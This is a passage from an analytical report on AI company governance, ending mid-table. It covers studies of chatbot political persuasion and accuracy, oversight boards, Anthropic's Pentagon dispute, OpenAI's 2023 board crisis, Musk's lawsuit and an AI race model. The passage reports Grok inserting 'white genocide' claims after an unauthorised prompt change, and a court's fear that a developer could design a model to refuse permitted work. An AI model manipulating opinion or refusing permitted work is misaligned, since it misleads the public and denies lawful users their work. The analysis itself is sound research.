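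There is a good case for this change. Propaganda usually does its damage gradually, after release, when a company can monitor how customers use its model and close their accounts. A test before release cannot show who will run a campaign or whether anyone will believe it.

The replacement is a weaker check on OpenAI itself, though, because managers write the usage rules and can change them. The Safety and Security Committee can still halt a release, but the framework no longer calls for a persuasion rating that might prompt it to. Google DeepMind, which has no special board, added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. This contrast is some evidence against the view that nonprofit control makes a company take this harm more seriously.

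### How persuasive are the models?

The largest study so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), came out three months after OpenAI's revision. It had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with the model's position on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and raised agreement by about 9 points more than in a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

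Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point to the persuasive effect, whereas telling a model to fill its argument with facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. A conversation with a model was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message by the same model, so tests on static propaganda, like those on GPT-2, may understate what newer systems can do.

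The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Across the study, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

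False claims do not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more convincing. The inaccuracies more likely arise because a model that has to produce dozens of facts runs short of true ones. A developer could therefore train a model to be more accurate without necessarily making it less persuasive, though the public would still have to deal with a very persuasive machine.

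Experiments on elections have had similar results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises research in the United States, Canada and Poland in which models persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. In the American experiment, conducted with about 2,300 people before the 2024 election, a model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland shifted by about 10 points. In all three countries, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

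These are large effects by the standards of political advertising, but the participants were paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people will choose to have long, fact-filled arguments about politics with a chatbot. The evidence on tailoring is also less settled than their result suggests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites a 2024 study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

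### Could an outside body decide?

Meta lets outsiders make some of its decisions about content. Its Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, is a panel of lawyers, journalists, former politicians and others, paid through a trust that Meta funds but cannot revoke. The Board can order Meta to restore or remove individual posts, and Meta must obey unless that would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, but Meta only has to respond. The Board has no say over who runs the company or whether it releases an AI model.

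One of the Board's cases involved a video edited to make President Biden appear to touch his granddaughter inappropriately. In February 2024 the Board let the video stay up, because Meta's rule covered only videos altered with AI to make people seem to say things they hadn't said. But it called the rule incoherent, and Meta soon announced that it would label a much wider range of altered content. The Board could not, however, stop Meta from ending its fact-checking programme in the United States in January 2025, and complained afterwards that Meta had acted hastily.

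A similar body for chatbots could review only a tiny fraction of their answers, most of which are private. It could be more useful if it made binding rulings on general questions, such as whether a model may argue for a candidate.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral outside "staged release board" that would choose who gets to test a model early. OpenAI, by contrast, chose its own research partners for GPT-2. If a board chose them, researchers could publish unflattering results without worrying that the developer would cut off their access. The board would improve the evidence behind a release decision but would not make the decision itself.

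### Is there a release worth stopping?

Misinformation is a weak justification for a veto over releases, because a campaign consists of many small acts by many people, and a propagandist who cannot use one model can use another. Hackenburg and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that anyone can download from Meta and had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Blocking the release of GPT-4o would at most have delayed access to that ability.

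The developer had some influence even there, because the second model was itself a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained through OpenAI's paid service. A company that monitors how customers use such services can make this harder, though a determined group could presumably train an open model to do the same job.

The developer's design choices matter more than computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which were roughly the same size but differed in the training OpenAI gave them after pretraining. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a bigger gain than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Its share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower. A committee that reviews only major new models could easily miss a change like that. To prevent such a drop in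 accuracy, a board would have to set a standard for accuracy and make managers test every update.

The case for independent control is strongest where the people running the company might be spreading misinformation themselves. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions and started publishing those instructions. Rival models with the same abilities do little to reduce this risk, because a rival cannot quickly copy the audience. A usage policy offers no protection either, because it binds customers and not the owner. Without blocking a release, independent directors could require the company to publish every change to a chatbot's political instructions and name whoever approved it.

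## Does the fear of surveillance and lost privacy justify independent reviewers or limits on use?

Fears about AI and privacy usually concern one of two threats. The first is that a company might gather personal data and then misuse it or let it leak. The company decides what to collect and who may see it, so it can both cause this harm and prevent it. The second is that a government might use a company's model to watch a whole population. In that case, the government decides whom to watch.

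DeepMind appointed independent reviewers to deal with the threat of surveillance and lost privacy. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass domestic surveillance, and the government punished it.

### The Royal Free records

In September 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), signed an agreement that gave DeepMind access to patients' data. According to Inside Privacy, the agreement covered partial, identifiable records of about 1.6 million people. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app to help doctors spot acute kidney injury.

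Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), ruled in July 2017 that the hospital trust had broken the law. The ICO's main complaint in *Royal Free* (2017) was that the hospital did not adequately tell patients that it would use their data to test the system. The ICO could have fined the hospital up to £500,000. Instead, SecurityWeek reports, it asked the hospital to establish a legal basis for the project, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit. The ICO set no specific requirements for DeepMind, because the law then made the hospital responsible as the "data controller".

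The case showed that the law barely applied to DeepMind, which processed the records. Independent reviewers at the company might have provided the missing oversight.

### DeepMind's independent reviewers

DeepMind announced a panel of reviewers in February 2016, when it launched its health unit. The hospital had signed the data agreement five months earlier, so the panel could not have questioned it beforehand. The nine people named in the panel's first report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017) included Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, and Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament.

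DeepMind chose the reviewers itself, but Suleyman and King (2017) wrote in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that it wanted people "who could be angry and critical". Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society said in a statement published by the Science Media Centre that the reviewers had their own budget and unfettered access, and signed no non-disclosure agreements. They met quarterly and reported publicly once a year, but DeepMind did not have to follow their advice.

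The reviewers' first report came out two days after the ICO ruled that the hospital had broken the law. ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* says the report agreed that the original deal was unclear but found no evidence that anyone had breached it. This is compatible with the ICO's ruling, because a hospital can keep to a deal that is itself unlawful. But patients learned that the hospital had broken the law from the regulator, not the reviewers. Quartz also reported that, despite their access, the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data.

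The panel was better at asking about the unit's future. As far as it could tell, DeepMind did not share patients' data with Google. But the panel warned that the public would struggle to believe this would last, according to Digital Health News' *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception* (2017). In 2018 the panel asked DeepMind to explain how it planned to make money, according to Digital Health News' *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018).

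That November, DeepMind announced that the team behind Streams would join Google, and the panel ended. There is no sign that Google moved the team to escape criticism. But the panel's authority came from the unit it reviewed, so an ordinary reorganisation that removed the unit also removed the panel's authority. DeepMind's managers were still negotiating for more independence from Google then, so they could not have guaranteed the panel's future even if they had wanted to.

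The reviewers would have been harder to remove if the hospital's contract had required independent review for as long as anyone held the records, whoever owned the company. The contract could also have let the hospital withdraw the data if the review stopped. Meta's Oversight Board has similar protection in its irrevocable trust.

### What a regulator can demand

A regulator does not depend on the company's goodwill. On 14 October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents, as first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The FTC also plans to make top executives testify. These details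 come from one unnamed person familiar with the investigation, which is about possible violations of consumer protection law.

An investigation does not establish that either company did anything wrong, but it does show how the FTC's powers differ from those of DeepMind's reviewers. The reviewers could look at whatever they liked because DeepMind let them, whereas the FTC's authority does not depend on the consent of OpenAI or Anthropic.

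The request for marketing and privacy policies makes sense because the United States has no general federal privacy law. The FTC relies heavily on its power to punish deception, so it needs to compare what a company promised with what it did, and a company that promises little is harder to catch. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation goes further. Since 2018 it has given people rights to see and delete their data and put duties directly on companies that process data for others. Those duties would have closed part of the gap in the Royal Free case.

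A special board therefore adds fairly little protection against misuse by companies. It might notice a problem sooner than a regulator, but patients and users need someone who can act on their complaints. Neither Anthropic's trustees nor OpenAI's nonprofit directors have that job.

### How AI could help a state watch everyone

Mass surveillance used to require many people. To spend five minutes a week reviewing the messages, movements and purchases of each of 340 million Americans, a government would need about 700,000 full-time analysts, any of whom might leak the programme or refuse to take part. AI could do the same work with a small staff. It could also combine individually harmless pieces of information into a detailed profile of someone's politics, health and friendships.

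Much of this might be legal. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Both points appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the dispute.

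A developer can refuse to sell its model for surveillance or forbid that use by contract. Such a contract is hard to enforce. Once Anthropic has supplied a model for the Pentagon's systems, it cannot see users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down, so it would probably learn of a violation only from a leak.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Their terms of use were looser than ordinary customers' and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security risk at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

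That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The district court later found it hard to see how one company could be both a danger to national security and essential to it.

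Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even for non-military work. A formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

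Anthropic told an appeals court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two places because the Pentagon had used two laws.

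| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a risk? | No, because it cannot reach a model after delivery and nothing suggested sabotage | The Pentagon could reasonably think so, because Anthropic might design Claude to refuse permitted work |
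| Did the government break the Constitution? | Yes, by retaliating against a critic and by giving no hearing first | No |

The district court also found that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. It accepted that the Pentagon can choose its own suppliers.

The two courts disagreed less about the facts than their rulings suggest. The district court emphasised that delivered models don't change and that the Pentagon tests each new one before using it. The appeals court considered an earlier stage, when Anthropic designs the model. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate the design. Anthropic does train its models to refuse some requests, so the fear is not absurd. But every developer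 does that. Anthropic stood out because the Pentagon no longer trusted it, even though the Pentagon had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

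### Did Anthropic's structure affect the decision?

The law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg think company structure helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to the Pentagon. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), they argue that OpenAI can present a military contract as income for its nonprofit's charitable work. Anthropic has no charitable parent to fund and exists mainly to develop AI safely, so it cannot easily describe a controversial contract as good for its mission.

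This argument about incentives is plausible, but it is not evidence of who decided what. In the district court's account of the negotiations, Amodei exchanged the emails, attended the February meeting with Anthropic's head of policy, and issued the refusal. The account does not mention the trustees. They may have advised Amodei privately, but they could not have forced the refusal through the directors they had elected, who did not become a majority of the board until April.

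Anthropic's public benefit charter may have made it legally safer for its directors to refuse to drop the limits. The company told the court that dropping them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". But OpenAI's commercial arm is also a public benefit corporation, and it announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time the government cut Anthropic off. OpenAI said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed in a message to staff as "safety theater". Whether or not he was right, the two companies had the same legal form and reached different outcomes with the Pentagon.

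Ordinary companies can set similar limits. In 2018, after its employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. This suggests that a special structure may matter more for keeping a promise after the managers or the political climate change than for making it. It is not yet clear whether Anthropic's structure would do this, because the people who set its limits still run the company.

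### Should a company limit what a government may lawfully do?

The Pentagon's defenders object that nobody elected Amodei. The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. The institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations", because officials who answer to voters should set the terms of war.

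This argument is strong where the military depends on one supplier. According to the Pentagon's negotiator, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. No army would want to call a contractor during an attack. A trust would not make the arrangement more democratic, since Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors.

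Anthropic can fairly reply that it has no veto, because it offered to help the Pentagon switch to another company, and Hegseth himself said there were many others. But this also reduces the good its refusal could do, because a government that wants to watch its citizens can buy a different model.

The limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance also deserve different answers. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use in autonomous weapons mainly because it thought Claude was not reliable enough, and the Pentagon can test that for itself. Surveillance is harder to leave to elected officials, because they could use it against the opponents, journalists and voters who are supposed to hold them to account. Restricting surveillance to lawful uses is also a weak limit when the law predates the technology and the officials who want the surveillance are the first to interpret the law. Congress would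 be the best body to set new limits, but until it does, companies have a reasonable case for refusing to allow this use.

This is where a special structure could add most to existing privacy protection. The FTC can investigate a chatbot company, but it is part of the same government that punished Anthropic, and privacy laws commonly make exceptions for national security. A company whose directors don't depend on investors may be better able to give up government money, but it still cannot protect itself from a government that bars it from contracts. Anthropic had to seek that protection from two courts, and its trust and charter gave it no special standing in either.

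If Anthropic wanted its limits to outlast its current managers, it could write them into its charter and require the trustees' consent to change them. It would also have to decide whom the limits protect. The company says it exists to benefit humanity, but the disputed surveillance limit covers only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population.

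## Who enforces the mission when it costs money?

Directors who neglect a company's mission will usually face no consequences unless someone can take them to court or remove the people responsible. People have tried both at OpenAI. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but had to take him back within days. In 2026 Elon Musk, an early donor, took OpenAI to trial, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose, and lost because he had sued too late.

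### Who can go to court?

Standing is the right to bring a particular case. People injured by an AI system may have standing to sue for their own losses, but they generally can't ask a judge to make the developer follow its mission. Only the people in this table can do that, and most of them have some reason not to.

| Structure | Who can sue over the mission | What might stop them |
|---|---|---|
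| Nonprofit, such as the OpenAI Foundation | Its directors and the state attorney general; in California, sometimes a donor | Directors would be suing colleagues, attorneys general have many other duties, and donors must prove that their gifts came with terms |
| Delaware PBC, such as Anthropic or OpenAI's commercial company | Stockholders with 2% of the shares, or with $2 million of shares if the company is listed and that is less | They usually gain when the company puts profit first |
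| Anthropic's purpose trust | The other trustees, Anthropic, the founders' company and a few large, long-standing stockholders | Several of them are people whom the trust is supposed to check |

The attorney general is the only enforcer whose job is to represent the public. In California, nobody else could enforce a charitable trust until 1964, when the state's supreme court let trustees sue, partly because it saw practical problems in leaving enforcement to one official. A California court later went further and let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles, which had accepted money for a professorship in heart and chest surgery and then failed to hire anyone qualified. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers relied on both cases in January 2026 when she ruled that Musk had standing (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate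 Governance* points out that Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, does not let donors sue over directors' duties.

The stake a shareholder needs to sue a PBC over its mission depends on whether the company is listed. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May 2026, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Its shares were not listed, so the 2% needed to sue was worth about $17 billion. At Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026, $2 million of shares is now enough, and an advocacy group could conceivably buy that many to sue. It would then have to persuade a court that no sensible person could have approved the directors' decision. Few people have brought such a suit against any PBC.

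Removing someone is quicker than suing. The OpenAI Foundation can dismiss the commercial company's directors, and Anthropic's trustees can replace most of its board, without going to court. OpenAI's directors had similar freedom in 2023.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board then had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. On Friday 17 November the other four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Brockman as the board's chair, and he resigned the same day. The four directors didn't need anyone else's consent, because investors had no vote.

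Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, played a central part in the negotiations. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off. The directors held out and appointed a new interim chief executive late on Sunday.

On Monday Microsoft assured every OpenAI employee of a job, and nearly all of them signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed it. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, and the fourth director, Adam D'Angelo, stayed.

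The employees had money at stake as well as their jobs. Investors had been preparing to buy shares from them. After the dismissal, some pulled out and considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. When the sale went ahead in February 2024, it valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year. An employee with shares worth $1 million at the old valuation could now sell them for about $2.8 million.

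### What the dismissal can prove

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because it was concerned about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its research. The lawyers also found that the board had the right to dismiss him but that his conduct did not require it.

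Employees and investors therefore did not overrule a decision to stop a dangerous model, because there was no such decision. But the directors who commissioned the review had replaced the ones it examined, and OpenAI did not publish the full report. Toner has said that the aim of firing Altman was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. Both accounts may be true, because part-time directors learn about dangers mainly from the chief executive and cannot oversee safety if they don't believe what they hear.

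The episode shows that a legal power to dismiss the chief executive can fail within a week if the staff and the main supplier oppose it. Their reasons for opposing it are much less clear. The employees may have wanted to save their shares, and they may also have been loyal to Altman or angry at a board that had barely explained itself.

The 2026 testimony of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, counts against a purely financial explanation. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, she said that Altman had misled senior leaders and sowed distrust among them, which is close to the board's complaint. She still wanted him to remain chief executive, apparently to save OpenAI, which she testified had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

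A board that could point to a specific danger might have done better. Employees might give up their shares over a failed safety test, even though they would not over an unexplained loss of trust. This is untested, because no leading developer's board has publicly dismissed a chief executive over safety.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He argued that the money had created a charitable trust on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology open source. He also claimed that Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. He dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026.

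The judge had said a year earlier that she would be inclined to block OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control if the donations had created a trust, but it was much less clear whether they had. Fortune (2025) quotes the law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari, who compared a donor to a parent who cannot decide whether a grown child goes into social justice or investment banking. She thinks a donor needs a binding contract to stop a nonprofit from converting.

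Musk's best evidence came from Brockman's private notes. In September 2017, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. That autumn, after the founders quarreled over control, he and Altman assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit. In November, Brockman wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a public purpose.) He also wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit" from Musk. At the trial, Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

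The judge's January ruling contains other evidence that outsiders had not seen. In March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project so that it could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". After OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. The nonprofit would receive only what was left after investors' returns passed a cap of more than $250 billion.

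OpenAI replied that Musk had donated without conditions and had wanted a for-profit company himself, as long as he could control it. He had also proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla. By the time of the trial, he owned a competitor, xAI.

Timing was the weakest part of Musk's case. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither message. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He filed the federal lawsuit almost four years later, in August 2024, but his two claims had time limits of two and three years, according to The Ringer (2026).

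On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the case, including a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust. MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reports that the jurors had to answer only two of the eight questions on their form.

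The court therefore never decided whether Musk's money had created a trust or whether OpenAI had betrayed it. Musk had asked for as much as $150 billion to go to charity, for Altman's removal from the board and for an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Fortune (2026). He called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California. As of early December 2026, no ruling on an appeal is known. According to The Ringer, he is unlikely to succeed because appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact. If he did, the case would most likely return to the lower court, which would have to answer the six remaining questions.

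Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a mission erodes gradually. A donor who sues at the first sign of change may do so before any breach has occurred, while one who waits until the change is obvious may miss a deadline that began running years earlier. Musk testified that he had realised what was happening in three phases, the last of them around 2022, but the jury evidently didn't accept that this meant he had sued in time. The attorneys general of California and Delaware were more successful in 2025 because they negotiated their conditions before OpenAI completed its restructuring.

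### The pull back towards profit

*Amoral Drift* starts its theory of why missions erode from a scenario by the economists Hart and Zingales. A bidder offers a high price for a responsible company in order to run it more profitably and less responsibly. Most shareholders sell, since none feels responsible for the outcome. Directors who foresee this abandon the company's principles first, to make it a less attractive target. Hart and Zingales call this process amoral drift.

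A bidder cannot easily do this to OpenAI or Anthropic, because ordinary shareholders don't control either of them. *Amoral Drift* argues that the pressure comes instead from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own shares and are indispensable to the company. Young companies give them shares because they have too little cash to pay for scarce engineers and computing power.

Paying employees in shares can make them more willing to take risks. Suppose a reckless strategy is equally likely to triple a company's value or bankrupt it. An employee on a fixed salary gains nothing if the strategy works and loses their job if it fails. An employee paid mostly in shares would see them worth 1.5 times as much on average, and could probably find another job if the company collapsed.

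The events of November 2023 fit the theory's account of power very well, but Murati's testimony suggests that they fit its account of motives less well.

The trial evidence suggests that OpenAI's founders were drawn to profit earlier than the theory implies. When Brockman wondered how he might reach $1 billion, OpenAI was still a pure nonprofit that had issued no shares. Its founders wanted a for-profit company partly because donations could not pay for enough computing power. Brockman's notes and his 2017 letter with Sutskever show that they also wanted one because they hoped to get rich. Superstakeholders may make it hard to reverse a change of direction the founders have already chosen.

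Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is evidence against the theory. Anthropic's shareholders include its employees, as well as Amazon and Google, which supply its computing power. Yet the company refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, at a possible cost of billions of dollars, and these shareholders did not make it back down. Employees may also push a company to follow its mission, as Google's did when they protested against a military contract in 2018. The theory would be more convincing if it could predict when shareholders will defend a mission and when they will sacrifice it.

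The chapter suggests paying employees partly in shares that they receive only if the company meets safety goals. But someone would have to measure safety, and such shares typically pay out after three years, while a researcher's work may cause harm much later. The chapter also considers raising money through loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The company could then pay its staff in cash, and existing shareholders would lose part of their stake if they moved it away from its mission. But few investors want to lend on those terms, and frontier AI costs far more than they could supply.

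### Who can say no?

Employees forced OpenAI's board to reverse its dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 even though the board had the legal right to dismiss him, so formal powers are a poor guide to who controls a company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test. A person has control only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done, and have something to lose by failing to act. OpenAI's old board could challenge and dismiss Altman, but it didn't trust the information it received and couldn't make its decision last.

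They want every developer to say publicly who inside the company can stop a model. An adequate answer must include:

- a named person who owns the decision
- the date on which the arrangement took effect
- a number that an outsider can check
- a stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would do better on this test than Anthropic's trust. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has said that it formally requested two delays, though he gave no dates or details. Anthropic has named its trustees and said when they gained the right to choose most of the board, but it has not published how many decisions they changed.

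No one has tried the test on a developer, and the paper discloses that three of its authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. The paper also accepts that a record achieves little by itself, and that "the name is decoration" if nothing happens to a manager who overrides a warning without giving a reason.

### Could a structure work without anyone seeing it?

Defenders reasonably argue that these structures can influence a company even if they rarely stop anything. Managers may never propose a plan they expect the board to refuse. Trustees can choose cautious directors, and a negotiator can tell an investor that the mission rules out a certain term. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that bank supervisors use their mildest powers a thousand times for every use of the harshest, and that frequent stops might only show that problems are getting too far before anyone intervenes.

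But outsiders who see no interventions can't tell whether a company is behaving well because its board is watching or whether the board is failing to act. Switzerland's financial regulator, for example, worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The Musk trial produced one hint that OpenAI's structure did constrain its managers. In February 2022 Altman shared a plan with Microsoft to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". Managers would have little reason to do this if the structure never got in their way. But the plan's stated purpose was to reduce the legal risk that arises when a charity benefits private investors, so the structure may have created legal problems for OpenAI without making any model safer.

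Better records could settle much of this.

| Possible hidden influence | Record that would reveal it | Other explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees choose more cautious directors | Candidates considered, who proposed or rejected them, and why | The chief executive wanted the same people |
| The mission strengthens the company's hand with investors | Successive drafts of the terms, with the demands that the company refused | Investors were competing and would have given way anyway |
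| Managers soften a plan before the board sees it | Dated versions of the plan, with written objections and replies | Customers, lawyers or regulators had already asked for the change |
| Overseers change a release without blocking it | The number of decisions that changed after a challenge, and what changed | The changes were trivial |

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of stops. They propose that companies write down each challenge before the decision, because an objection added afterwards could not have affected it. An independent supervisor would see the full record, including the names of those who objected, while the public would get a summary. This would let companies publish useful counts without exposing junior staff or helping competitors.

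At present, outsiders mostly learn such things when someone sues. Brockman's notes and Scott's message became public because of Musk's case, and Kolter disclosed the committee's two delays when he testified in it. Although the case failed to enforce OpenAI's mission, it has so far produced the best evidence of how the company treats that mission. But discovery is slow and covers only what the parties dispute, and Musk's case was mainly about events before 2024.

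It did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, where about two months passed between the first signs of trouble in May 2026 and the audit that explained them. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that companies should record such delays. OpenAI could also publish the date when someone first told the Safety and Security Committee about the trouble. Readers could then tell whether the committee failed to act on a warning in May or had no chance to act because it heard only in July.

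## Can one careful company matter in a race, or are outside rules needed?

Even a company that keeps to its mission may fail to prevent a disaster if a less careful rival builds the dangerous system first. The fear of losing can also make careful companies take less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this threat.

### The race model

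Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team chooses its level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions don't change that probability.

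Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, measures how much the team minds a rival succeeding. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and both choose a safety level of 0.5. The stronger team wins by 0.3 to 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If the weaker team instead cuts its safety level to 0.2, it wins by 0.4 to 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 80%.

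How far the teams cut safety depends on what they know. Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's, and *µ* and *e* are both 1. If both have chosen a safety level of 0.5, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 to it, so it gains about 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 more likely to end in disaster, so it also loses 0.005. These cancel, so neither team has a reason to change. With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1, which is complete safety.

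The table shows the risk of disaster from the model's formulas when *µ* is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
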